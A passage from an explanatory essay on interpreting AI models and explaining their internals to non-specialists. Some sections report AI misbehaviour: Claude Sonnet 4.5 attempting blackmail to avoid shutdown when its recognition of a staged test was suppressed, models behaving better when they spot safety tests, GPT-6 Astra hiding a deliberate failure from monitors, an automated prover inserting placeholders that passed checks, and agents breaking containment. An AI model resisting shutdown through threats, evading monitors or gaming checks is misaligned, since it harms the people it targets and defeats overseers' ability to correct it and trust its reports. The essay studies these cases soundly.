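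Another problem is that the score treats AlphaZero's move as the only right answer. That move is usually excellent, but another may be just as good, so the score measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than strength at chess. The score may also underestimate what the players learned, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

The results also do not show how far a concept extends. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the study used only standard chess positions. It reports that another network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level, falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. A network's knowledge may therefore depend more on familiar positions than its strength suggests, and a player who learns from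 it may end up with the same limitation.

Schut and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, which is about right. The scores are reasonable evidence that the world's best players can learn something from a few dozen of AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence that they learned the concept in the vector.

People can also learn from a program without anyone looking inside it. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, summarised in Bau Lab's course notes, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were more likely to be good than earlier ones had been. The study covers far more players than the chess experiment, but it cannot show which ideas the players picked up, or that AlphaGo caused the improvement.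 Extracting concepts is worth the trouble only if it teaches people faster than watching does, or teaches them things they would not notice by watching, and neither study tested whether it does.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

A model's knowledge of medicine is harder to check than its knowledge of chess, because AlphaZero can evaluate a chess move in seconds, but testing a claim about a disease requires new patients.

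Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a project with the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and methylation (chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active). It then trained a classifier on the network's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

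Goodfire's researchers wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that its activations encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

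To test the idea without the network, they built a simple formula from measurements that a laboratory can make. They started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, or 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they resampled the training data. They built similar formulas from other signals and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study:

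| Signals in the formula | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The AUC measures how well each formula ranks patients above healthy people, and 0.5 again means chance. The result for fragment length is promising, but with 25 people the intervals overlap too much to show that it is a better signal than methylation. The combined formula scored 0.51 on Parkinson's patients and controls, which suggests that it does not detect just any brain disease.

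Nobody has yet confirmed the finding in a large group. Goodfire says that larger studies are under way, and Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that Prima Mente is following patients over time. Goodfire also acknowledges that its tools show what the model uses, not whether this reflects the disease. Fragment length might instead reflect how people collected the data. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is too strong for a result whose interval starts at 0.56. The original report argues, more modestly and more convincingly, that looking inside a model can help scientists decide which hypothesis to test first.

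The finding was also much easier to pass on than AlphaZero's plans. Biologists already measure the length of DNA fragments, and cancer researchers use it for early detection. Only the link to Alzheimer's was new, and it fits in one sentence. Nobody could put AlphaZero's plans into a sentence like that, so the grandmasters needed dozens of puzzles to learn them.

### Training a new word into a model

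People sometimes invent a word when existing ones are not enough. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes doing the same for machine concepts. A good new word, like "doomscroll", is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful. A word for the precise arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific, and "thing" is too general.

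They also think new words would stop researchers from assuming that a model's concepts are human ones. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind people that what the neuron tracks may differ from human ideas of sentiment in undiscovered ways.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might capture the same concept as a new word, but argue that it would be awkward to use and hard to combine with other ideas. A single word is easier to combine, as when people who have the word "house" make "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people have begun to grasp, but it doesn't explain how they come to grasp it. Hewitt et al. also concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as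 understanding it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach new words to a language model. Before a model processes a word, it converts the word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers gave a small Gemma 3 model a new word with its own embedding, e, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into requests (x) such as "Give me a ___ answer", and paired each request with a response that showed the concept (y⁺) and an ordinary response that did not (y⁻). Training then found the embedding that would

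minimise E[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)] over e,

where E is the average over the examples. The loss L is low when the model finds y⁺ more probable than y⁻, and also more probable than it did before training.

Researchers trained one new word for each of seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples per word. On 100 new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples. For instance, the model's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word brought the model's average down to about 2, closing 98% of the gap.

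The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked its replies by replacing the new word in the request with Gemma's explanation and measuring whether the behaviour stayed the same, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

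Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call a word like this a machine-only synonym.

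Plug-in evaluation shows whether an explanation works on a model, but it cannot show whether it would teach a person the right thing. The description for the wrong-answer word called for replies with random words, broken sentences or spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it made the answers worse than the training examples. Yet a reader would not learn from it that the word was supposed to mean an incorrect answer.

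People had also chosen the seven concepts and could already name them. The closest to a machine concept was a word for responses that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with this word, and 28% of the time with five examples instead. The researchers did not test whether the word helped people recognise such responses. So far, the method is a good way for people to teach a model a concept, but there is little evidence that it helps people learn a model's concepts.

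### Letting the model teach

A good teacher adapts to each learner, which puzzles and new words can't do. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a long conversation, keeps track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the learner understand the model more accurately.

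They imagine a language model that plays chess as well as AlphaZero. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then introduce a concept with a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone, and answer questions along the way. The grandmasters had no such help. They could study AlphaZero's line but couldn't ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest making this possible in future studies.

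Kim and colleagues propose a research programme with hypothetical examples but no experiments, and they discuss several limits. A model often cannot correctly explain why it behaves as it does, much as native speakers can form sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. Claude's false account of how it does addition is a real example. A conversation may also leave out important behaviour, so it is a poor way to get a complete explanation. Conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson and no two will be the same. Researchers could use another language model as the learner to save money, but that would not show whether people learn anything.

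The method's most serious limit is that it depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people, and that methods which inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a chance to learn from models while it lasted. That chance may already be shrinking, since GPT-6 Astra could hide a deliberate failure from OpenAI's monitors. Tracking the learner's misunderstandings adds another risk, because a model could use them to choose a false explanation the learner will accept.

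Kim and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard they call open-model surgery. Researchers would change a model's activations during the conversation, ask it to explain what had changed, and compare its answers with the effects they measured. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it did not control. This is a sensible way to test a tutor, but it works only where researchers already understand the model well enough to know what their changes should do.

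### Proofs that few people understand

In mathematics, a model can write out everything it has found, and people may still not understand it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of one unit make four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit long makes a fifth. Erdős proposed a ceiling on the number of pairs for any number of points, and the model constructed arrangements that exceed it.

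According to Park, the model used methods from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for entirely different purposes. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a companion paper on the same day. They reported that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before other mathematicians could understand it. In a sense, the experts did the teaching rather than the model. This depended on people who already knew the mathematics, as decoding the modular-addition network had.

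A computer can check a proof without any of this knowledge. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write out each step in a formal language, and the program verifies that it follows from the earlier ones. Park describes two attempts to do this for the Erdős result. In one, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's library of number theory with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed a version, but only by assuming the two deepest results the proof relies on. So even when a check succeeds, someone must be able to tell which parts the computer verified and which were only assumed.

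Later in 2026, AI companies released fully computer-checked proofs of other famous conjectures. If people have stated the theorem correctly, such a check leaves almost no doubt that it is true, but it does not show which idea makes the proof work or where else that idea might be useful. By contrast, a grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's plans can use it in a new game without being able to prove that it is sound.

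In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that standard, the model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture was unfinished until the nine mathematicians had explained it, and a computer-checked proof that nobody has explained is unfinished too.

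## Explaining model internals to non-specialists

Someone who has found something inside a model usually has to explain it to people who have never heard of an activation. Most of these people already have some idea of how a chatbot works, and it is often wrong. In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of the US adults surveyed thought that ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten replies. At most about a third chose the right answer, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

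People who have the wrong picture of how a model works can misunderstand a true statement about it. Someone who imagines a database would take "the model knew the answer but did not give it" to mean that the program found the entry and withheld it. The actual finding may be only that a probe could rank the right answer above the wrong ones. The explanation therefore has to start by saying that nobody typed the answers in and that the program calculates each word from numbers it learned during training.

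### Missing names, borrowed words and vivid examples

The things researchers find in models have no everyday names, so researchers label a concept vector with the nearest ordinary word. Readers then assume the vector represents exactly what the word means.

It is especially easy to read too much into lists of words, such as those the Jacobian lens produces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the lens, points out that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them, so readers supply the relation themselves. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an affair, and "threat" and "survival" while it read that it would be shut down. Those four words would also be a fair summary of the emails,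 so they don't show on their own that the model had a plan.

Verbs usually used for people cause similar trouble. A researcher may write "thinks" to mean that the network computes an intermediate result, but most people use the word for beings that are aware of something. InternetUA's *Нове дослідження Anthropic розпалило суперечки про свідомість Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes critics who objected for this reason when Anthropic used phrases like "the model thinks".

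Removing every such word can make an explanation too technical. In a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay critical of the paper, an AI researcher restated the finding in neutral terms, saying that a transformer keeps a few readable directions in its residual stream, which hold intermediate values that many later components reuse. This is accurate, but few people outside the field could follow it. A plainer version would be that Claude works out intermediate results on the way to an answer, that many parts of the network use the same results, and that Claude can often report them when asked.

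A metaphor can help if it matches the calculation. In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, Bergmann (2026) asks which words move to the tip of the model's tongue. This is close to the calculation, because the lens measures how strongly an internal state pushes the model towards each word. Bergmann also describes the words as being "on the model's mind", which suggests awareness, something the lens doesn't measure.

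Another problem is that a vivid example hides how little of the model researchers examined. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the patterns the lens picks up, called the J-space, account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When researchers removed the J-space's contents, multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Someone who has read only about the spider may think researchers can now watch everything Claude does, when those researchers have seen part of one kind of processing.

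Audiences also want different things, and experts in other fields may not want an account of the mechanism at all. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted more than the reasons for a particular prediction. Much as they might with a new colleague, they asked about the system's known strengths and weaknesses, whether it tended to be strict or lenient, and what its developers had optimised it for, none of which a diagram of the network's features would have shown.

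### How a paper about a workspace became a story about consciousness

The reception of the workspace paper in July 2026 shows several of these problems at once. The paper compares Claude with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which information becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it. Philosophers call information *access-conscious* if its owner can report it, reason with it and act on it. They distinguish this from *phenomenal* consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what a headache feels like. The paper is about access and takes "no position" on how access relates to experience. It also does not claim that Claude reproduces the theory's whole architecture, which relies on signals looping back through the brain.

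The company's summary keeps this distinction but uses warmer language. It opens by comparing Claude's processing with activity in the reader's brain. It says that a word can be "on its mind", has a section headed "Claude thinks in its J-space", and describes Claude "privately noticing" a test. It also says plainly that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, and that perhaps no experiment could settle the question. But the full discussion of consciousness comes near the end, after all the examples.

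Anthropic wrote in its summary that the results have "something substantial to say about access consciousness", but it declined to make a claim about experience, which is the sense of consciousness that most readers know. Many readers were also already inclined to see experience in chatbots. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67% of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for it.

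Bergmann reports that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. Some headlines presented the work that way too. The Chinese title of 智东西's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026) says that Anthropic has found that Claude "grew" consciousness and that a Google DeepMind scientist approves. According to the article itself, that scientist, Neel Nanda, found strong evidence of some kind of "cognitive space" in language models, which is a much weaker claim. The article also says that his team reproduced all the paper's core conclusions on an open model, whereas Anthropic's summary says that he replicated some of the paper's findings.

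Other outlets were more careful but still left a strong impression. Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, put "mind" in quotation marks. The Washington Examiner's *AI-model Claude has ‘internal neural patterns’* called the discovery a new frontier in the conversation about AI consciousness. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) said that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything, then noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. Any paper comparing conscious and unconscious processing would use the word often, whatever it claimed, but someone skimming this one would probably remember the word.

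The headlines also credited Claude with creating its own workspace. Axios described Claude as carving it out, and Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* described Anthropic's AI as creating "its own brain space". Anthropic had written that nobody designed the J-space and that it emerged during training, which means Claude did not decide to create it.

Careless reading explains only part of this. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the paper at Anthropic's invitation. They think a conscious machine should have a workspace that makes information widely available and lets the machine monitor itself, and they call the discovery of something similar in Claude "a landmark in consciousness research" (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). A reader who accepts their theory could reasonably treat the paper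 as some evidence of consciousness, whatever its stated position.

Erik Hoel, in his Intrinsic Perspective essay, puts more of the blame on Anthropic. He argues that its publicity leaves people thinking that subjective experience is the only thing language models still lack. He also objects that the lens finds whatever a model is disposed to say, so any "workspace" it finds is bound to look reportable. This objection seems too dismissive of the experiments in which researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" and the number of legs in the answer changed. Those results suggest that the model used the word in its reasoning, which doesn't follow from its being able to report the word. But Hoel is right that the results can be described without the theory of consciousness, and a writer who wants to avoid this misunderstanding should probably do so.

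The summary also drops smaller caveats. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. The lens showed "damn" in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before it was trained as an assistant. The paper tentatively suggests that the model was registering its own failure, but warns that the word may be a response to the instruction. The summary says that the words appear "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" and leaves out the other explanation.

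The blackmail result changed more. In the paper, suppressing the signs that Claude recognised the test led to 13 blackmail attempts in 180 runs. In the summary, Claude threatened blackmail "some of the time". In the overview at the top of 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), a Chinese analysis, Claude made the threat, and readers can't tell that it didn't do so in 93% of the runs. The same article argues, more persuasively, that the talk of consciousness drew attention away from the more troubling discovery that a model can recognise a safety test and behave better because of it.

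### How a working hypothesis became "99% of neurons"

Nick Cammarata's October essay on neurons drew a similar response, though consciousness was not at issue. Cammarata called it an "informal research essay and working hypothesis" and said the outlook for understanding networks "may be far better" than he had feared. His 99–100% figure was for the last layer of one retrained image classifier, and his 90% figure for a language model came from preliminary checks.

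高 (2026) announced in the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that everything had been overturned, that AI is not a black box and that 99% of its neurons are clearly visible. This applies a figure for one layer of an image classifier to AI in general. MIT Technology Review called Cammarata's essay an "explosive claim that's upended the AI world". *Media Monitor*, summarising that article, kept the doubt in a short headline, reporting that a researcher claims AI models "may be easier to understand".

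Cammarata's own title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, made the mistake easier. It has no hedge, and below it Cammarata writes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the caution about the 90% is in a note, where he explains that he does not think a single score matters much, but that early reviewers felt "unanchored" when he took the number out. People reading technical explanations want a number, but if the text contains several, a headline writer is likely to choose the largest.

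The essay also uses the example of a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now says that it was detecting a V shape that both have in common. This example is easy to understand and repeat, but it concerns one neuron in a program that labels pictures, and it doesn't explain how a language model decides what to do with somebody's email.

Jacob Hilton's complaint that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture fits the title and the headlines better than the body. Someone who hears that 99% of neurons are visible will probably conclude that developers can check what their models are doing. That conclusion would be dangerous in a year when, as *Media Monitor* notes, AI companies' agents had broken containment, often without the companies' knowledge.

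Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. A duller title, such as "Most neurons in some models seem to have one main job", would have helped more than this clarification, because headline writers could have shortened it without making it false.

### Why guidance did not produce good explanations

In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (2025), Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues tested whether clear rules would prevent these failures. They asked 124 participants to design explanations for a machine-learning tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Different participants received different forms of policy guidance, and the researchers expected some forms to work better than others.

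Whichever guidance they received, participants had trouble writing good explanations, meeting the requirements in their policy, and providing evidence that they had met them. Abba Omar and colleagues think this was partly because participants failed to imagine what their readers needed, particularly readers without technical training. The experiment compared kinds of guidance, so it did not test this directly. But this failure would explain why more detailed requirements did not help, since developers can't learn what patients find unclear from a rule requiring clarity.

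Suppose the tool finds no sign of disease. The patient may want to know how often that result is wrong, whether to see a doctor anyway and when to come back. A developer can describe the model's overall accuracy and highlight the parts of the photograph that most influenced the result without answering any of these questions. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend teaching developers to think about their audience. This seems sensible, but someone would need to test whether it improves the explanations.

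Many scientists long assumed that people misunderstood or distrusted science because they lacked information, and that supplying it would solve the problem. Researchers call this the deficit model. In *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), the US National Academies concluded that it is inadequate, because people interpret information according to their existing beliefs, values and needs, and more information does not reliably change their minds. They recommend listening to the audience as well as addressing it. Someone explaining an AI model can do this simply by asking a few patients what they would like to know before writing anything.

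### What European law requires

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment had worked.

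The Court held that the person must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company may be able to comply by saying how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. For example, it might tell an applicant that the same application with no missed payments would have passed. If the company says that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

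This fits with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run a model on changed inputs instead of relying on feature attribution. Such an explanation is easier to understand than a list of feature contributions, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the credit case, this one also covers decisions that are not automated. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.

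It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its formal date still appears to be 2 August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which now take effect for Annex III in December 2027, so people probably cannot count on it before then.

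Both rights concern decisions about a particular person, and neither entitles anyone to know what is inside a model. An account of features or concept vectors would usually satisfy neither. Article 86 would not cover the retinopathy tool, which would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. A user who reads that Claude recognises safety tests has no claim under either provision. For most findings about model internals, the quality of the explanation therefore depends on whoever writes it.

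### Five things to state

An explanation of a finding should cover five points for any reader. The blackmail result is a useful example because people left out so much detail when they repeated it.

1. **The claim.** Name the model and the situation, and say what changed. "In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail more often when researchers suppressed internal signs that the test was fake" is a claim someone could check. "Claude secretly knows it is being watched" is not.
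2. **The evidence.** Say what the researchers did and give counts. They removed the lens vectors for 28 words and fragments such as "fake" and "fictional", and attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.
3. **The share examined.** This was one scenario and one model. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's activity, and the lens shows little of use in roughly the first third of the layers.
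4. **The chance of error.** If the removal had made no difference, all 13 attempts would have fallen in the runs with the vectors removed only about once in 10,000 times. With 180 runs, the true rate in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%. The lens can also be wrong. At some points it lists words that the researchers cannot make sense of, and they have not measured how often this happens.
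5. **What the finding does not show.** It does not show how often Claude would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, that other models would do the same, or that Claude has experiences. Most runs still ended in a refusal on ethical grounds, so suspicion of the test was not the only thing restraining it.

Writers often leave out the fourth point because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). People trusted figures only slightly less when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range, but vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. So "between 4% and 12%" is probably better than "some of the time" for both accuracy and trust.

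### One finding for three readers

The five points stay the same for every audience, but their length and order should depend on what the reader has to decide. Someone who uses Claude to handle email needs to know whether to do anything differently:

> In a staged test designed to provoke bad behaviour, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI program, the chance to blackmail a man who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers blocked signals inside the program linked to words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So it seems to have behaved well partly because the scene looked staged. The researchers looked at only a small part of what goes on inside the program, and nobody knows how often anything like this would happen with real email. If you let an AI program send messages for you, it's a good idea to read them first.

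This version leaves out the lens, the layers and the margin of error, because none of them would change what the user does. It keeps the counts because, without them, "it tried to blackmail someone" would frighten people more than the evidence warrants.

A journalist has to decide what to print and will probably shorten whatever the researcher provides. It makes sense to supply a headline that is already short and true, and to rule out the likeliest mistakes:

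> **Suggested headline:** AI behaved worse in a safety test when researchers blocked its signs of suspicion
>
> Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an invented scenario. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs after researchers suppressed internal signals linked to 28 words, such as "fake" and "fictional". The model still refused in most runs. The method captures less than a tenth of the model's activity and sometimes gives readings that nobody can interpret. The result does not show that Claude is conscious, that it secretly wants to blackmail people, or that 7% of its users are at risk. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Useful questions for the company are how it chose the 28 words and what happens when it suppresses the signals for 28 unrelated ones.

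The last question matters because removing almost anything from a network can disturb its behaviour. A journalist can ask it without understanding the lens, and the answer would help readers judge the result.

A regulator has to decide whether a developer's safety tests are good evidence, so the version for a regulator should begin with what the finding means for those tests:

A good score on a staged safety test may overstate how safely a model behaves elsewhere, because the model may recognise the test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs. With its internal representations of 28 test-related words and fragments removed, it did so in 13 of 180 (7%, with a 95% interval of 4–12%). The interval reflects only chance variation between runs of this scenario, not errors in the method or the risk in deployment. The experiment covers one scenario and one model,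 which newer ones have since replaced, and other models may or may not behave the same way. A developer that relies on staged tests should report how often its model recognises them, how its behaviour changes when that recognition is suppressed, how many runs it made, and what happened when it removed unrelated representations of similar strength. It should also report results from scenarios the model is less likely to recognise.

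The regulator's version is the longest and least vivid, and it does not mention what Claude was "thinking". An official comparing several developers needs figures that mean the same thing for each, which a striking transcript from one company would not provide.

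## Checking whether the audience has understood

Asking readers to predict what a model will do on cases they have not seen is a better check of their understanding than asking whether the explanation was clear or whether they now trust the model. A reader can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand it, and more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. People who explain models often use ratings of clarity and trust because they are quick to collect, and researchers use them too. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies how explanations written by language models affect "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust".

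### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes how people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after they had to explain something or apply what they knew. People overestimate their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capitals. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A list of a model's features could easily mislead readers in this way.

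Chromik and colleagues tested this on 107 people recruited online, most of whom said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a program's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to the feature attribution method SHAP. Participants rated their understanding of the program from 1 to 7 at five points:

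| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the program's estimates | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the program worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about what it would predict | 4.63 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.64 |

On average, participants got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations had made them more confident, but they still understood little, and they lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after seeing their scores. In a second group of 40 people, supervised by a researcher, writing their own explanation was enough to lower the ratings significantly. Asking readers to explain a model in their own words may therefore work in an interview but not in an online form. Everyone took the test after seeing the explanations, so the experiment doesn't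 show how much the explanations helped.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), readers found explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but not what was left out. A good test should therefore include some questions to which the right answer is "the explanation does not say". For example, a tester could ask readers of the short account of the blackmail test written for email users whether other companies' AI programs would behave the same way. A reader who answers yes or no has added something that was not in the text.

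People can also rate their own understanding too low. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which showing people a model's workings improved their measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood the model.

### The prediction test and its control

A prediction test needs a baseline, new cases and a control group:

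1. Collect cases that the audience has not seen and record what the model does on each. Include as many wrong answers as right ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the model can score 90% just by giving the correct answers.
2. Split the cases into two sets. Half of the participants should start with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty does not look like learning.
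3. Ask everyone to predict the model's answers on their first set. This gives the baseline.
4. Assign people at random to two groups. One group reads the explanation. The control group reads a text of the same length that contains nothing specific about the model, such as "The program compared this case with patterns it had learned and chose the best match".
5. Test everyone on their second set and compare the improvement in the two groups.

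In an invented example, the group that reads the real explanation improves from 60% to 68%, and the control group improves from 60% to 66%. Without the control group, the explanation would seem to have raised scores by eight percentage points. But six of those points probably come from practice or closer attention, so only two are due to the explanation's content.

Even those two points may be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and 20 questions in each round, the margin of error is about four points either way. Detecting a two-point effect reliably would take around 900 people per group, while a five-point effect would take about 150. The experiment with four chess grandmasters was far too small to answer a question like this.

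The questions can take two forms. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and a changed version of the input, and predict the output for the changed version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the two rounds of a counterfactual test in formulas, which in simpler notation are

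ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

P is whoever makes the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. The explanation is useful if ŷ₂ matches the model's real answer to x′ more often than ŷ₁ does. A control group adds a third prediction, P(x, y, c, x′), where c is the uninformative text.

A high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because people can sometimes predict a model correctly from a wrong account of how it works. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a warning that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a model when they shouldn't. Researchers still need to intervene on the model to check whether the explanation is true.

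### Which explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments designed to isolate how explanations affect people's predictions of a model's outputs. They used two small neural networks, much simpler than today's language models. One judged whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, predicted a network's outputs, saw one of five kinds of explanation and then predicted the same outputs again.

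Two kinds of explanation produced a clear improvement. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input and lists the features that matter most in that formula. It raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 20). The Prototype method shows a similar example that the model treats as typical. It raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points (95% interval 1 to 18). A combination of four methods produced no clear improvement, although students gave it some of the highest ratings.

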